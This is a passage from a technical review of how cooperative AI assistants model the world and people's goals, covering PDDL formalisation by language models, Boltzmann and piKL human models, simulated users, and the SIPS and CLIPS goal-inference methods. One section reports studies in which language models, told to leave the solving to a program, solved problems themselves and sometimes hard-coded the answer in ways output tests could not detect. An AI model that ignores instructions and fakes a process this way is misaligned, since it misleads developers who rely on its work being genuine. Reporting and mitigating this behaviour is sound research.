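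Another difficulty is that one sentence about a warehouse with 10,000 boxes can expand into tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a short Python program that generates the problem file. With this method, the best models made no mistakes on the paper's benchmark, whose problems had up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children to feed. When the models wrote the PDDL directly, they used up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text in which a model works through a problem) on the larger problems.

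These results address the complaint about labour better than the complaint about coverage. In each study, the researchers gave the language model a description of the objects and at least the names of the actions. No such list exists for a real household, so a person or a program still has to identify objects such as the dishwasher. For now, a developer might have an expert write the domain file once and let a language model write the problem file for each new situation.

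### Language models that solve the problem first

A planner is useful because its answer follows from the model of the world by a sound search. That guarantee fails if the language model works out the answer itself and writes it into the file. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 outputs for this behavior, from three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The tasks were scheduling problems, logic puzzles and stacking blocks, and the prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program.

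The models tried out solutions anyway in 85 per cent of cases, and spent 24 per cent of their reasoning tokens doing so. This was usually wasted effort, because the finished program searched for the answer again. But 9 per cent of the programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the model's reasoning. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that just printed it failed, whereas 32 per cent of the 84 programs that did their own search were correct. When it was right, testing the output couldn't distinguish programs that printed the answer from programs that searched for it.

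The habit was weaker in PDDL, where it appeared in 51 per cent of cases and took up about 4 per cent of the reasoning text. It still matters for a cooperative agent, which uses the same world model to consider every goal the person might have. A file that includes the solution for one goal could distort the agent's conclusions about all the others.

Warning the models in the prompt cut the behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had more success by replacing names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97 per cent of the tokens the models had spent on solving, with no loss of accuracy. They tested the method on two kinds of scheduling problem, but not in PDDL.

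### Errors that pass the syntax check

A syntax checker finds missing brackets, and a simple comparison with the domain file finds objects that nobody declared. Other mistakes produce a perfectly readable file. The kitchen model could contain any of these:

| Mistake | Result | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state omits that the person's hand is free | No plan exists | Run the planner |
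| Handing over a fork doesn't remove it from the giver | One fork serves three guests | Run the plan in a separate simulator, or compare it with the description |
| The goal is two forks when the person needs three | A sound plan for the wrong dinner | Read the goal back to the person |
| The person's effort is 1 instead of 3 | She gets her own fork | Try cases where the cheapest plan is known |

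The planner exposes only the first mistake. A plan validator, a program that checks each step of a plan, can't catch the others if it uses the same faulty file. If the file allows one fork to be in three hands, the validator will accept a plan that puts it there. This happened in the ring-sorting problems, where language models often wrote files that let the robot take a ring from underneath another one. Without the plan reader, the success rate on those problems fell from 93 to 40 per cent.

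*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such checks can be trusted when the domain file is already correct. A problem file passed if it was readable, fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and was judged by a language model to match the description. On problems involving time or numerical quantities, 93 to 100 per cent of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the researchers' reference file, even allowing for different object names. Some of the mismatches are harmless, because two files can describe the same task in different ways. On three simpler domains, where a program could test whether the files had the same meaning as the reference, 93 to 100 per cent did.

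Language models cannot yet reliably judge whether these files describe the task correctly. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the language model's verdict on 13. It accepted 3 files that misstated the task and rejected 8 that were faithful. A developer can use these verdicts as hints about where to look for errors, but needs other tests before letting the agent act. Rosa and colleagues suggest checking whether a plan for the generated problem also works in a trusted version. For a cooperative agent, the developer should also test whether the world model leads to the right conclusions about people's goals, which none of these studies did.

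### Learning the model from recordings

A neural network can learn a world model without anyone describing the actions by hand. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one on recordings of an agent using the web. Given the current page and an action, the model predicts what the agent will see next. The agent can compare the predicted results of several actions before it clicks anything, and it can also train on predicted pages.

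This greatly widens coverage, because a developer can add an unfamiliar website from recordings of it, without listing preconditions. But the developer can no longer read the model. If a PDDL model wrongly predicted that an order would go through with an empty basket, she could correct it for every shop by adding one precondition. With a network, she has to collect more examples, retrain it and test it again, and it may still make the same mistake on a page that looks slightly different. Some systems combine the two approaches. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, for example, plans with the game's rules but learns to predict the person's actions and the reward.

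Zhi-Xuan plans to keep the model explicit for web agents. The grant proposal describes a Web Agent Planning Language, in which developers would model websites in just enough detail for planning and inferring what a user wants. In related work from another group, *Web Verbs* (2026) proposes typed descriptions of the actions that websites offer.

There is no sign of a public release of the Web Agent Planning Language as of December 2026. Zhi-Xuan scheduled a prototype for the project's first year and an open-source browser extension for its second. The second year may not be over, since Zhi-Xuan received the doctorate only in 2025. Plans for the third year include automating the writing of the models.

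## Modelling how people and partners choose

A world model for a shopping site lists the links a user could click and what each click would do. The assistant also needs a human model to predict which link a user who wants a refund will choose.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say that a model of human choice should predict people's choices accurately and carry over to situations that nobody has studied. Theories of choice have tended to achieve one of these by sacrificing the other.

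### Perfect and noisy rationality

The oldest option is to assume that a person always takes the best action for her goal. An engineer who knows that goal can then calculate what the person will do in any situation. But the model gives every action except the best one a probability of zero. If she takes one wasteful step on the way to the cutlery drawer, no goal can explain it, and an assistant applying Bayes' rule has to divide zero by zero. Since the 1970s, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have also shown that people depart from rational choice in systematic ways.

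It is safer for an agent to assume perfect play from an opponent than from a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch where they would earn 8 if its partner played perfectly, but gets 1, the worst possible result, when its partner blunders.

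Boltzmann rationality allows for blunders. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the total reward that a person with goal θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The model gives that action the probability

πᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Suppose she needs a fork. There are clean ones in the drawer, in the dishwasher and in a picnic basket in the garage, and fetching one lowers her utility by 1, 2 or 4. The formula gives these probabilities:

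| β | Drawer | Dishwasher | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.01% |

When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to perfect rationality. Small mistakes are more likely than large ones. The meaning of β depends on the units of reward, so if the engineer halves all the utilities, β must double to give the same predictions.

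The formula also treats mistakes as independent accidents, but people often repeat a mistake for the same reason. Suppose a person who wants a fork doesn't know that the forks have been moved, and on three mornings in a row she opens the old drawer, which now holds napkins. If the model makes that action nine times as likely for someone who wants a napkin as for someone who wants a fork, the three mornings favour napkins by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. The assistant has treated the effects of one false belief as three independent pieces of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated errors distort inference in this way whenever it assumes noisy rationality.

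### Planning with limited search

A limited-search model explains some of these mistakes by assuming that a person plans towards her goal but stops early, perhaps after looking a few steps ahead or comparing a handful of plans. Say she wants a bottle from a locked cellar, and the key hangs in the hall. The best plan is to fetch the key first. But if she looks only one step ahead, and judges each step by how close it brings her to the bottle, she walks straight to the cellar door and has to go back for the key. A Boltzmann model with a high β would assign this detour a very low probability, whereas the limited-search model predicts it and predicts that she will do the same at the next locked door.

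Collins and colleagues defend this kind of model on the broader grounds that people have limited time, memory and attention, and that many of their systematic errors can be explained as a reasonable use of these resources. The theory therefore keeps the main advantage of perfect rationality, which is that it applies to new situations.

This makes the assistant's task harder, because it has to infer how far ahead the person looks as well as what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that inferred a person's preferences together with one of two biases, short-sighted planning or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The researchers had to decide in advance which biases to look for.

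### Copying recorded behaviour

An engineer can also skip the theory and train a neural network on recordings of people's behaviour, so that it predicts a person's next action directly from the current situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. How well it works depends on how many recordings there are. Ho and Griffiths describe a series of attempts to predict which of two gambles people would choose. With data on 90 pairs of gambles, models built by psychologists and economists usually beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With more than 10,000, a neural network beat every existing theory, although a mixture of the classic theories matched it with far less data. An agent learning to help one family lay the table would have far fewer than 10,000 recordings to learn from.

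Even a crude imitation of people can be much better than assuming that they play as the agent does. Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They trained some agents with copies of themselves, a method that had recently produced very strong agents for competitive games. They trained another agent with an imitation of people made from about eight recorded games in each kitchen.

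Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The agents that had trained with copies of themselves developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in one direction and kept colliding with people who came the other way until the person gave in. The gap in scores was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around these habits.

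Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the imitation had helped only by exposing the agent to more varied play. Later work suggests that varied training can provide much of the benefit. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people in the ring-shaped kitchen scored higher with an agent trained on a range of conventions than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant. But the variety has to cover people's goals too. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with many different partners who all aimed to make onion soup. When a person brought only tomatoes, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

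### Planning that stays close to imitation

A model trained to imitate people captures their habits but often plays worse than they do, particularly when those people are skilled. The chess program Maia learned from roughly 10 million games by players rated between 1900 and 1999, but it is clearly weaker than those players except in the fastest games.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. It starts from an imitated policy τ, the anchor, and looks for the policy π that maximises

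expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the anchor, and is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ sets how much a departure costs. When the other players' policies are fixed, the solution is short:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

If the anchor makes all actions equally likely, τ(a) cancels out and the piKL formula becomes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. So piKL in effect adds habits, represented by the anchor, to Boltzmann rationality.

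Suppose that in the recordings a person carries plates by hand 60 per cent of the time, uses a tray 30 per cent and stands idle 10 per cent. Carrying by hand is worth 1, using the tray 2 and standing idle 0. With λ = 10, piKL predicts 59, 32 and 9 per cent, close to the recorded habits. With λ = 1, the tray becomes the most likely choice at 56 per cent, but carrying by hand is still at 41 per cent. With λ = 0.2, piKL predicts that the person uses the tray 99 per cent of the time.

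For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard tree search that makes roughly the same trade-off when it starts from an imitated policy. Adding the search to Maia raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for those around 1100. This fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. With well-chosen settings, the combined model also won more than 85 per cent of its games against imitation alone. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, piKL did not clearly improve the predictions, but it could match the accuracy of imitation while scoring 1.4 times as much. Meta, where most of the team worked, later used piKL in Cicero, a Diplomacy player that also negotiates.

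### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared most of these options in the Minecraft game where an assistant helps a person build a house. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both can move, place blocks and break them, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are allowed at any moment. They share a reward of 1 for each correct change and a penalty of 1 for each wrong one.

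The recordings were of 18 episodes by five people, who built alone in half of them and with an experienced player's help in the other half. Laidlaw and colleagues trained three imitation models, one on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on both, and then made a piKL version of each. They trained two more models on the reward alone. One used PPO, a common model-free algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes the model roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with tree search.

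Cross-entropy measures how well each model predicted people's actions. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took, so lower is better. The comparison also included how much of a house each model built alone in ten minutes.

| Builder | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
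| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means that the imitation model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15 per cent. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than treating all 20,000 actions as equally likely. The PPO model also built much faster than people, finishing 79 per cent of the house in three minutes compared with their 25 per cent, so it behaved like a Boltzmann model with much too high a β. A lower β would have slowed it down by adding random mistakes, but the result does not show how well such a model would predict people.

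The imitation model predicted people's actions best but was not the best partner to train with. Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts one action at a time, always from a situation that a real person had reached. In training, the model has to act for a whole episode, which can last 1,500 steps. At one mistake per hundred steps, it would make 15 mistakes in an episode that long. Each one can lead to a situation unlike any in the recordings, such as a half-built wall, where the model is more likely to make another mistake. An assistant trained with this model learns to help someone who gets half as much done as a real person. The planning in piKL brings the simulated builder back to the blueprint after a mistake.

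Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, with the pair finishing more of the house and the simulated person needing fewer actions. Those trained with PPO and AlphaZero did worst. Three of the eight test partners were themselves piKL models, which may have favoured the assistants trained with piKL. Only one of the eight assistants, trained with the piKL model in the table, later worked with real people.

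The same trade-off appeared when they adjusted how closely piKL followed the imitation. At the closest setting, piKL had a cross-entropy of 1.91 but built only 65 per cent of the house in ten minutes. At the loosest, it built 82 per cent, slightly more than people did, but its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. They chose the setting in between. An engineer who builds a human model this way should check whole episodes as well as single predictions, for instance by comparing how fast the model and real people finish.

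A remaining weakness of the chosen model is that it plans as if the assistant will do nothing. If a person leaves the roof to the assistant because the assistant is good at roofs, the model can represent that choice only through the imitated habits.

### Telling goals from biases

All these models predict actions from a goal. An assistant has to infer the goal from the actions, and sometimes no amount of observation can settle which goal is right. Suppose a person who can reach both a biscuit and an apple takes the biscuit four times out of five. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula explains this if the biscuit is worth 1.39 more to her than the apple. With β = −1, which describes someone who chooses worse actions more often than better ones, the formula fits her choices equally well if the apple is worth 1.39 more. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, because multiplying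 both β and Q by −1 leaves the formula unchanged. The assistant therefore can't tell from her choices whether to bring her biscuits or apples.

Nobody is that perverse about everything, but milder versions are common. A person may want to eat more fruit but give in to whatever is in front of her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have decided from his manner that he has the better cards.

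They proved that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some way of planning would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They also show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, does not solve the problem. Reversing both the goal and the planner makes the explanation hardly any longer. Some empty explanations are also about as short as any can be, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way, or that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. They argue that a sensible account, with her real goals and biases, is longer because it has to describe those biases in detail. This last claim is a conjecture, and the whole result depends on measuring length in a reasonable language.

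An engineer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which the behaviour itself does not contain. The most common is that β is positive, or more generally that people come fairly close to getting what they want. Few people would dispute this for someone fetching forks, but it is much less safe for someone gambling or trying to quit smoking.

Another remedy is to record people whose goals are known, learn how they plan, and apply the result where people's goals are unknown. The Minecraft recordings are an example, since the researchers assigned the blueprints. This method assumes that people wanted to build what they were asked to build, and that they make the same sorts of mistakes when they choose their own goals. Asking people what they want also helps, provided the assistant assumes that their answers are mostly honest and well informed.

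### When the human model is wrong

Some errors in a human model matter much less than others. A person's choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value. If her β is 1 and the assistant assumes 2, it will conclude that the biscuit is worth 0.69 more than the apple, when the true figure is 1.39. It will still rank the two correctly, but if exchanging an apple for a biscuit takes 1 unit of effort, it will wrongly decide against the exchange. An unnoticed bias is more serious because it can reverse the ranking.

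The type of agent matters too. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues gave a planner one model that imitated human players and tested it with another, made from different recordings of the same kitchen. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but when the model was slightly wrong, the pair got stuck in loops. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with the same imitation model handled the mismatch much better. In the Minecraft comparison, the assistants trained with near-perfect builders came last, which shows that a model that is too competent can be worse than one that is too slow. Both studies measured how well the pairs performed, but neither tested whether the agent had correctly inferred a preference that the researchers did not already know, which is where Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would be most serious.

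### Language models as simulated users

A person talking to a chat assistant can say anything, so a planner has no list of actions to search. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to act as a person with a given task, and perhaps training it further on real conversations. Developers already test customer-service agents in a similar way. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase.

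Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and compared them with 31 language models on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent of the time with simulated customers. The simulators were too helpful, tending to give every detail at once where a person might just ask for help with a return. Training with such users gives an assistant little incentive to learn to ask questions. The simulators were also too polite. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and more capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

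The errors also depend on who the real user is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. Its success rate with real people differed from these figures by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On tasks where the agent failed all five attempts with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 31 per cent of American participants. Some of that difference is expected, because five failures in a row may be partly bad luck. In both studies, the people played customers from written instructions, and someone whose own money is at stake may behave differently.

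A simulated customer may also be unable to do things that real customers often do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that the one in τ-bench cannot decline its goal, because its instructions let it stop only when the goal has been met. Telling a simulator that it may leave does not fully solve this. Google's researchers told theirs to quit if it became too annoyed, but still found a gap between its conversations and 4,146 real ones about buying clothes.

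Language models match people better in other respects. Zhou and colleagues found that the best simulators came close to people in how often they sought clarification and how they reacted when things went wrong, although no single model was best at both. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a comparison in which a change in conditions shifted people and their simulated twins by about the same amount. It also cites work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people do, and in which simulated customers understated the differences between groups. A developer might therefore trust a simulator more to predict which of two designs people will prefer than to predict how often either will succeed.

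Training on real conversations makes user simulators more lifelike, but it can also make them stray from their assigned task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) first trains a model on users' messages, then rewards it for keeping to its task while a second network classifies conversations as real or simulated. No other simulator tested beat the resulting model, UserLM-2.0, on both naturalness and keeping to the task.

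*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a larger gain from a small specialised model. The model scored 94.0 for similarity to recorded users, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, a much more capable general model. Several general models could keep up a persona almost perfectly. Most of Claude Opus 5's shortfall was in pacing and in how users reveal information over a conversation. An assistant learning when to ask and when to act needs a partner that is realistic in those respects.

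## Inferring goals from actions and words

An assistant infers a person's goal by using its human model to compare how likely her behaviour would be under each goal she might have.

A corridor with two goals is simple enough to work through by hand. A person stands in the middle, with goal A four steps to her right and goal B four steps to her left. The assistant starts by treating the goals as equally likely. If she steps right, she has 3 steps left to reach A and 5 to reach B. If she steps left, the figures are 5 and 3. The Boltzmann formula works with costs as well as rewards, as long as each cost has a minus sign:

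P(right | A) = exp(−3β) / (exp(−3β) + exp(−5β))

With β = 1 this comes to 0.88. The corridor is symmetrical, so P(right | B) is 0.12, and after one step right Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.88. At her next step, the costs of going right and left again differ by 2, so the same numbers apply. If she steps right a second time,

P(A | right, right) = 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98

Other values of β give very different answers:

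| β | Probability of A after one step right | After two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |

The assistant can infer a person's goal from her steps only because it assumes that people prefer not to waste effort. Each step right multiplies the odds on A by exp(2β), which is 7.4 when β is 1 and 1.6 when β is 0.25. When β is 0, she wanders at random and her steps carry no information. The goals must also lie in different directions. If both were to her right, a step right would bring her closer to each by the same amount, and the assistant would learn nothing about which she wanted.

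The choice of β therefore determines how soon the assistant acts. Suppose it will open a door for her at A once it is 95 per cent sure that A is her goal. With β = 1 it opens the door after two steps, but with β = 0.25 it is still only 88 per cent sure when she arrives.

An engineer who doesn't know β can have the assistant infer it along with the goal. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25. If the person takes two steps right, the probability that her goal is A rises to 88 per cent. If she steps right and then left, the two goals are equally likely again, but the probability that β is 1 falls from 50 to 31 per cent, because a purposeful person would rarely reverse direction.

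### Following a plan as it unfolds

In the corridor, anyone can see how far away each goal is. In a larger world, the assistant has to plan a route to each goal to find out how far away it is. Older methods do all of this planning before the person's first move, which is infeasible when a problem has 10³⁰ states.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoided most of this work with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS models a person as a planner with limited search, who examines a random number of possible states, heads for the most promising one, and plans again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens. An assistant that models her this way can also plan in short stretches. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, explained in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better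 understand human goals* that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

SIPS is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that represent a belief by a set of weighted guesses. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a set of guesses, each consisting of a possible goal and an empty plan, and gives them equal weight.
2. When the person moves, it checks whether the plan in each guess already covers this moment. If a plan has run out, the algorithm runs the planner for a short stretch towards that guess's goal.
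3. Each guess now predicts where the person should be. The algorithm multiplies the guess's weight by the probability of what it observed, given that prediction.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights. Poor guesses tend to disappear, and good ones are copied.

The belief in a goal at any moment is the total weight of the guesses that contain it. Most plans already cover the next move, so each step needs little new planning.

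Drawing a new set of guesses can eliminate the right goal too early. An optional step restores goals near the person's current position, or revises a plan from about the moment it stopped matching her movements. In the main tests, the method worked well without this step, using ten guesses for each possible goal.

### Plans that fail

People can often tell what somebody was trying to do even when the attempt fails. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, an 18-month-old watched a man carrying an armful of books bump into the closed doors of a cabinet, then went over and opened them for him.

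Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues tested this ability with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a player crosses a maze to collect one of three gems. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example, the player wants the blue gem, which requires two more keys from the bottom of the maze. Without collecting them, the player uses the first key on a door that leads towards the gem, and gets stuck. Methods that assume the goal is still within reach can't explain this, because the player can no longer reach the blue gem. SIPS can, because a planner that looks only a short way ahead would make this mistake. When the player picks up the first key, SIPS still assigns some probability to all three gems. It rules out the red gem when the player walks past the door to it, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the player opens the wrong door.

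The researchers compared these inferences with the judgements of eight people who watched ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The human judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model. In one path, the player turns back to fetch a second key. People and SIPS then switched their guess to the gem that required that key, while the Boltzmann model still rated a different gem as more likely. The Boltzmann model treats every wrong move as a random slip, so it interprets turning back as correcting a slip rather than changing plans.

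SIPS also worked on paths from real players, whose planning may not match its model. Five people each produced 30 paths. Three quarters of the way through a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in a game of stacking lettered blocks. These results are preliminary because so few people took part.

### How much faster it is

In a research statement, Zhi-Xuan describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than baselines that use inverse reinforcement learning, and Zhi-Xuan repeats the figure in the later grant proposal. The 2020 paper compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a complete Boltzmann policy for each goal in advance. This table gives the average time per step and how often each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through:

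| Test | Goals | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, baseline | Correct, SIPS | Correct, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 67% | 92% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.86 | 154 | 74% | 33% |
| Block Words | 5 | 4.15 | 63.6 | 91% | 56% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 28.0 | 1,069 | 87% | 5% |

SIPS was about 180, 15 and 38 times faster than the baseline in the last three tests, but 16 times slower in the taxi test, which has only 125 states. The only speedup near 1,000 times was in the time needed before the first move of the gem puzzle, which was 3.3 seconds for SIPS and 3,326 for the baseline. MIT CSAIL reported a speedup of 20 to 150 times over the same baseline. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) gives 12 to 85 times, but compares SIPS with exact Bayesian approaches.

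The baseline also did no better than chance in the gem and intrusion tests, because it had not finished computing its policies after sampling 250,000 states. A variant that was given the player's whole path in advance was about as accurate and as fast as SIPS. No real assistant could have that information, but the result suggests that SIPS gains most of its speed by focusing on the states a person is likely to visit.

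The research statement reports 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor. That figure may describe a newer, faster version of the software, although the statement cites the 2020 paper. At that speed, an assistant can easily keep up with a person, at least in puzzles of this size.

### Goals that nobody listed

The original SIPS chooses from a fixed list of goals, which may not include the person's real one. A longer list reduces this risk, but the time needed grows in proportion to the number of goals.

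In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended SIPS to suggest possible goals after each move. They used a version of Block Words in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words were possible. After each move, a simple statistical model of spelling suggests a few words that would complete the letters already stacked. Inverse planning then tests these words against every move so far.

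Suppose the player puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the spelling model generates "pink" as a possible word. The player then puts *t* on top of the *p* block. "Pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but somebody spelling it would not have covered the *p*, so inverse planning gives it a very low weight. The algorithm also divides each new word's weight by the probability that the spelling model would generate it. Without this correction, a word would gain weight just because the model is likely to generate it.

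The researchers asked 100 people to type their guesses as they watched. The extended SIPS's guesses scored up to 0.35 against people's on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over all the words and at most 0.32 for suggestions without inverse planning. Two groups of people scored 0.44 against each other. The extended SIPS matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. According to the research statement, it is as accurate as exact inference and can take as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

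Words are an unusually easy case because a dictionary and word frequencies provide statistics on which letters go together. A household assistant would need similar statistics for tasks, such as what people usually do after boiling a kettle.

### Adding words

The method behind the fork-fetching assistant is called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). It extends inverse planning to what people say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that a person arrives at a request in four steps:

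1. She has a goal and makes a joint plan for it, which covers both her own actions and the assistant's.
2. She looks at the next part of the plan and picks out the salient actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door.
3. She combines one or a few of these actions into a command, for instance that the assistant should unlock door 1.
4. She puts the command into words, such as "Can you unlock the door for me?"

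Only the fourth step uses a language model. The developers show it a few examples of commands with matching sentences. For every command that could have come from a given plan, the assistant uses the model to find the probability of the person's exact words given that command, then averages the results.

Suppose the person's movements have already raised the assistant's belief in goal A to 0.88, and she now says "Can you open the door?" To reach A she needs the assistant to unlock a door and hand her a key, so she might mention either action or both. Suppose the language model gives her sentence a probability of 0.029 if she means the door, 0.001 if she means the key and 0.003 if she means both. If these three commands are equally likely, the probability of her sentence given goal A is their average, 0.011. To reach B she needs only the key, so the probability given B is 0.001. Her sentence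 is therefore 11 times as likely under A as under B, which raises the assistant's belief in A to 0.99. The probabilities are small because any request can be phrased in many ways, but the change in belief depends only on their ratio.

Actions and words can clear up each other's ambiguities. In one test problem, the player asks for "the red key" when there are three, and CLIPS chooses the one that fits the player's route to the yellow gem. In another, the player asks for one red key while heading for a gem that needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

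The same reasoning can correct a misheard word. *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) uses the person's likely goals and plans as a prior for speech recognition. If a recogniser gives "potato" a likelihood of 0.6 and "tomato" 0.4, but the person's actions make a request for a tomato nine times as likely as one for a potato, then "tomato" has a probability of 86 per cent.

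### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

Because the joint plan includes actions for the assistant as well as the person, the assistant can easily mistake its own actions for evidence about the person's goal. Suppose that one goal needs the assistant's help and another does not, and that they are equally likely. Under the plan for the first goal, the assistant would start moving at once with probability 0.9. Under the plan for the second, it would stay still with probability 0.9. The assistant is unsure, so it waits for one turn. If it treats its own waiting as evidence, its belief that the person needs help falls from 0.5 to 0.1. After another turn of waiting, the belief is about 0.01, and the assistant may never help, although the person has done nothing to suggest that she can manage alone.

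The assistant chose its actions without knowing the person's goal, so it would be a mistake to treat them as part of her plan and infer her goal from them. CLIPS therefore leaves the probability of the assistant's actions out of the belief update and keeps only the probability of the person's actions and words. In the notation of causal inference, it conditions on do(aᴿ), which means that the assistant set its action aᴿ from outside the model. The person's reaction to the assistant is still evidence about her goal. If she stops and looks at the idle assistant, that is good evidence that she was expecting help.

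A third party watching the pair can use both players' actions to infer their goal, provided both are following the joint plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some earlier models of cooperation used this third-party inference formula for agents who were themselves taking part.

### How well CLIPS worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of the gem puzzle with four gems, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, where the person's goal was one of 6 to 12 household tasks. They compared it with inverse planning that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that used a language model to interpret the instruction without considering the person's goal. On the gem puzzles, they also compared it with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and with 100 people who each judged 15 problems.

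| Method | Gem puzzle: probability given to the true goal | Gem puzzle: correct help | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: correct help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
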